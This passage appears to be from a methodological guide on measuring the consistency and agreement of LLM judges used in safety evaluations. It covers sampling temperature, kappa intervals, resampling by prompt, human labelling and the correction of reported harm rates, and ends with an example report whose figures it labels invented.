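In the example, both sides are zero. If the judges agreed with themselves 96% of the time on average and with each other 94% of the time, the right-hand side would be 0.02. The other 4 of their 6 percentage points of disagreement would equal the average rate at which the judges disagree with themselves.

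*Rating Roulette* ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. One task was to decide whether a summary was consistent with its source, and another was to pick the better of two chatbot conversations. The accuracy figures are for the summaries and average the judge's accuracy on the two classes:

| Judge | Self-consistency (alpha), summaries | Self-consistency (alpha), conversations | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, sampling off |
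|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations. Turning off random sampling lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is no more than the ordinary variation between runs. These drops are therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that turning it off makes a judge less accurate. The gains from majority voting are more convincing.

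How often a judge repeats its own verdicts depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at a temperature of 0, but as few as 70% at a temperature of 1. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that a safety-evaluation toolkit from Japan's AI Safety Institute never set the temperature, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied. Across 20 identical runs, disagreement reached about 50% on responses near the pass mark.

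Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the judge always choose the most likely next word, reduced changes in verdict between runs but didn't eliminate them. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers, and one or two of seven borderline items still changed verdict at temperature 0. We can't estimate from seven borderline items how often ordinary verdicts change. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support a temperature setting, so for these judges the only option is to measure the variation.

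*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) shows that a judge's instability can be concentrated in a minority of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times at a temperature of 0, and gave the same verdict every time on 40 of them. On the other ten pairs, two runs disagreed about a third of the time, which brought the average disagreement over all 50 pairs to 6.4%. The overall winner was the same in every run, so this instability would matter more for deciding whether to block a single output than for comparing averages.

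Results can also be much steadier. Megahed and colleagues had 14 models label 1,350 financial news articles as positive or negative, five times each at a temperature of 0. Most models gave the same label all five times on 88% to 98% of the articles, but the smallest DeepSeek model did so on only 76%.

There is no standard number of runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. If the two judges with 10% random departures each took a majority of three runs, their agreement would rise from 82% to 94.6%, or to 98.3% with five runs. But if the study will run the judge only once per response, the single-run agreement is the figure to report.

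A team with a small budget can concentrate its reruns on the responses that the judges disagree about. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models on 14 judging tasks and found that disagreement within a panel of models was the best cheap predictor of which items were unstable. But rerunning only the disputed responses would make the judges look less consistent than they are, so the self-consistency figure should come from a random sample.

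### The cross-table and its margin of error

The cross-table counts how often each verdict from judge A occurred with each verdict from judge B. For judges that score severity from 1 to 5, publishing the counts for all 25 score pairs is better because readers can then recalculate agreement at any cut-off. When a rater has made several assessments, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest using the first or picking one at random.

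Invalid answers need their own row and column in the table comparing two judges. Megahed and colleagues found that 2.4% of the answers in their study were neither "positive" nor "negative". They calculated percentage agreement twice, once without the invalid answers and once counting them as disagreements. Dropping invalid answers without reporting them could hide a serious fault in a safety judge, such as refusing to assess the most dangerous responses.

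Exact agreement, kappa and within-one agreement all follow from this table, while top-k agreement needs the full rankings and the shuffling test. Each figure also needs an interval. An approximate standard error for kappa is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *p* is observed agreement, *e* is expected agreement and *n* is the number of responses. *Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials*, a study of hearing tests for infants, uses this formula and calculates the 95% interval as kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the two judges who each flagged 50 of 1,000 responses, with 20 in common, *p* is 0.94 and *e* is 0.905. The standard error is 0.0075 / 0.095 = 0.079, so the kappa of 0.37 has a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.52.

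The formula treats expected agreement as known exactly. The fuller formula by Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt gives 0.24 to 0.49 here, so the simpler formula's interval is somewhat too wide. Vanbelle and colleagues warn that both kinds of interval can be unreliable when agreement is above 0.90, which is common for safety verdicts. They recommend resampling instead. They also warn that several statistics packages calculate the standard error as if the true kappa were zero, which tends to make the interval too narrow.

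Both formulas also assume that responses are independent, which several answers to the same prompt usually aren't. Resampling by prompt allows for this:

1. Draw prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample.
2. Keep all the responses to each prompt, and count them twice if the prompt came up twice.
3. Recalculate the agreement.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

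Suppose the 1,000 responses came from 100 prompts with ten responses each, and disagreements on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.2. The variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and the interval of 0.21 to 0.52 would widen to about 0.11 to 0.63.

### What people should label

Having people review only the cases where two judges disagree is a known mistake in medicine, where it is called discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to assess tests without a perfect reference, advises against it because it misses errors that both tests share, which biases the accuracy estimates.

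The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the responses that both judges flagged, and another of those that both passed. Each label then counts in proportion to the number of responses it represents. If people label 328 of the 1,640 responses that both judges passed, each of those labels counts five times. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses this kind of weighting to check a classifier of police crash reports. The labelers shouldn't see the judges' verdicts.

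### Correcting a reported harm rate

Human labels show a judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful responses it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless responses it passes. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula that uses both to correct a reported rate:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge flags 20% of responses and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, correcting for its errors gives a true rate of 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. The 20% then consists of 11.4% flagged correctly and 8.6% flagged wrongly. So two judges with different raw rates could still replace each other for reporting a rate, if each judge's corrected rate is reliable.

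*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Suppose the 20% came from 1,000 responses, and the error rates were measured on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses labelled by people. The corrected rate would then be 14%, give or take about 8 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so using the same 200 labels on about three harmless responses for every harmful one would reduce the margin to about 7 points.

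In this example, it would be better to skip the judge and have people label 200 randomly chosen responses. Counting the harmful ones would give a margin of about 5 points. Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of seven LLM judges was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes on chatbot answers, for the corrected rate to beat the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. If the judge in the example had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, the margin would fall to about 3 points.

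The correction can fail in several ways:

- **The judge is barely better than chance.** The denominator of the formula is Youden's J. When it is close to zero, a small error in the numerator becomes a huge error in the result.
- **Harm is rare.** Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity flags 2% of responses. The corrected rate is 1.3% if its specificity is 99%, and zero if its specificity is 98%. Few human checks are large enough to tell these apart. If the judge flags less than its estimated false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative rate.
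- **The judge flags nothing.** *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported a rate of 0% and argues that such a figure places no limit on the true rate without human labels. With them, it can. If people had found that the judge catches 20% of harmful responses, zero flags in 1,000 would limit the true rate to about 1.5%.
- **The error rates come from other responses.** The formula still works if the new responses are harmful more or less often than the labelled ones. It doesn't work if the judge makes more mistakes on them.

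Fiedler's biology test shows how badly the last of these can go wrong. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

A method called prediction-powered inference did better. It starts from the harm rate (or here, the accuracy) in a human-labelled random sample of one model's outputs. It then adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's rate on all the outputs and its rate on that sample. The multiple is small when the judge is poor, so the result stays close to the rate from the human labels. The method correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimated lead of 14.9 points was too large. It also needs new human labels for a representative sample of every model's outputs.

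*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits they were given, reports the uncorrected rate as its main result and uses the corrected rate to check how much judge errors could matter.

### An example report

Suppose a team uses judge A to report an overall harm rate and rank five chatbots, and wants to replace it with a cheaper judge B. All the figures below are invented.

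| | Judges A and B |
|---|---|
| Cut-off | A severity score of 3 or more out of 5 counts as harmful |
| Largest acceptable difference | 2 points in the overall harm rate, and no change in the ranking |
| Sample | 2,000 responses: five chatbots' answers to 400 prompts, covering eight harm types |
| Runs | Five per judge; agreement figures use the first run |
| Self-consistency of verdicts | A 97%, B 95% |
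| Agreement on verdicts | 94.0%, kappa 0.76 (0.72 to 0.81) |
| Agreement on the harmful class | 80% |
| Same severity score | 71% (50% by chance, 0.42 after correction) |
| Scores within one point | 96% (77% by chance, 0.83 after correction) |
| Overall harm rate | A 14.0%, B 16.0%; difference 2.0 points (0.7 to 3.3) |

The intervals come from resampling by prompt. People labelled every disagreement, half of the joint flags and a fifth of the joint passes:

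| Verdicts | Responses | Number people labelled | Harmful among those | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | 240 | 120 | 108 | 216 |
| Only A flagged | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Only B flagged | 80 | 80 | 24 | 24 |
| Both passed | 1,640 | 328 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 2,000 | 568 | 156 | 280 |

Judge A caught an estimated 236 of the 280 harmful responses (84%) and passed 97% of the harmless ones. Judge B caught 240 (86%) and passed 95%. Both judges were wrong on an estimated 44 responses. The sensitivity figures are uncertain because, among the responses that both judges passed and people then labelled, only four were harmful. Sampling error in that count alone means judge A's sensitivity could be anywhere from 76% to 89%.

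| Harm rate | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot 1 | 25.0% | 27.0% |
| Chatbot 2 | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| Chatbot 3 | 13.0% | 14.5% |
| Chatbot 4 | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Chatbot 5 | 6.0% | 10.0% |

Judge B can't replace judge A for either use. The interval for the difference in harm rates extends beyond 2 points, and chatbots 4 and 5 swap places. Half of the difference comes from fraud, where judge A flagged 9.6% of responses and judge B flagged 17.6%. The team will clarify the rubric on fraud and repeat the test on new responses. In the meantime, judge B can do the first screening wherever people review every flag, because it caught slightly more of the harmful responses than judge A.
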